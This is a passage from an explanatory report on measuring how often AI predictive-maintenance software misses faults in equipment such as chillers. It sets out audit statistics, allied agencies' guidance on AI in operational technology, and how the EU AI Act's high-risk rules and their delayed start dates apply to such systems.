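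The rule also assumes that the inspections are independent and that technicians recognise every fault. Three thousand readings taken ten seconds apart on one chiller do not count as 3,000 independent inspections. If technicians recognise only 80% of faults, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), and the operator needs 3,750 inspections instead of 3,000 for the same limit.

Planned servicing is a cheaper way to collect the data. If a technician services every chiller once a year anyway, the operator can record the software's verdict beforehand and compare it with what the technician finds. This works as an audit only if the service dates don't depend on the software's scores and the technician tests for the faults in question. For operators who cannot afford 3,000 inspections, 300 can still reveal a miss rate above 1% among "certain" verdicts, which would be serious in many settings.

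### Official guidance and law

On 3 December 2025, agencies from the United States and six allied countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment (NSA, 2025). The guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025), advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, and to have a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends that staff learn to check the AI's output with other sensors or their own senses, a precaution that would have helped at Marshall.

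The agencies warn that people who rely too much on AI can overlook safety problems that it misses. They want operators to know what rates of false positives and false negatives to expect, but they do not explain how to measure false negatives in service. In their fictional example, a system that predicts failures in an industrial generator, the only risk they list is that the company might replace equipment too early. They define success as less downtime, lower maintenance costs and more effective equipment, and set no target for missed failures. A company could meet these targets without finding out how many faults its software had missed.

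The European Union's AI Act is binding law and sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the high-risk list covers safety components of electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, of road traffic systems and of critical digital infrastructure. It does not name railways or oil pipelines.

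These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the start date as 2 August 2028.

Even then, many maintenance systems may fall outside the high-risk rules. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission gives the example of predictive-maintenance software that works alongside other safety measures. It reasons that such software "merely helps prevent failures" and is not a safety component, because a malfunction would not endanger anyone. An inspection list that adds visits to an existing routine would probably be treated the same way. The argument is harder to make if the operator cancels routine inspections because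 the software classifies the machines as normal, since a missed fault could then go unnoticed until it caused harm.
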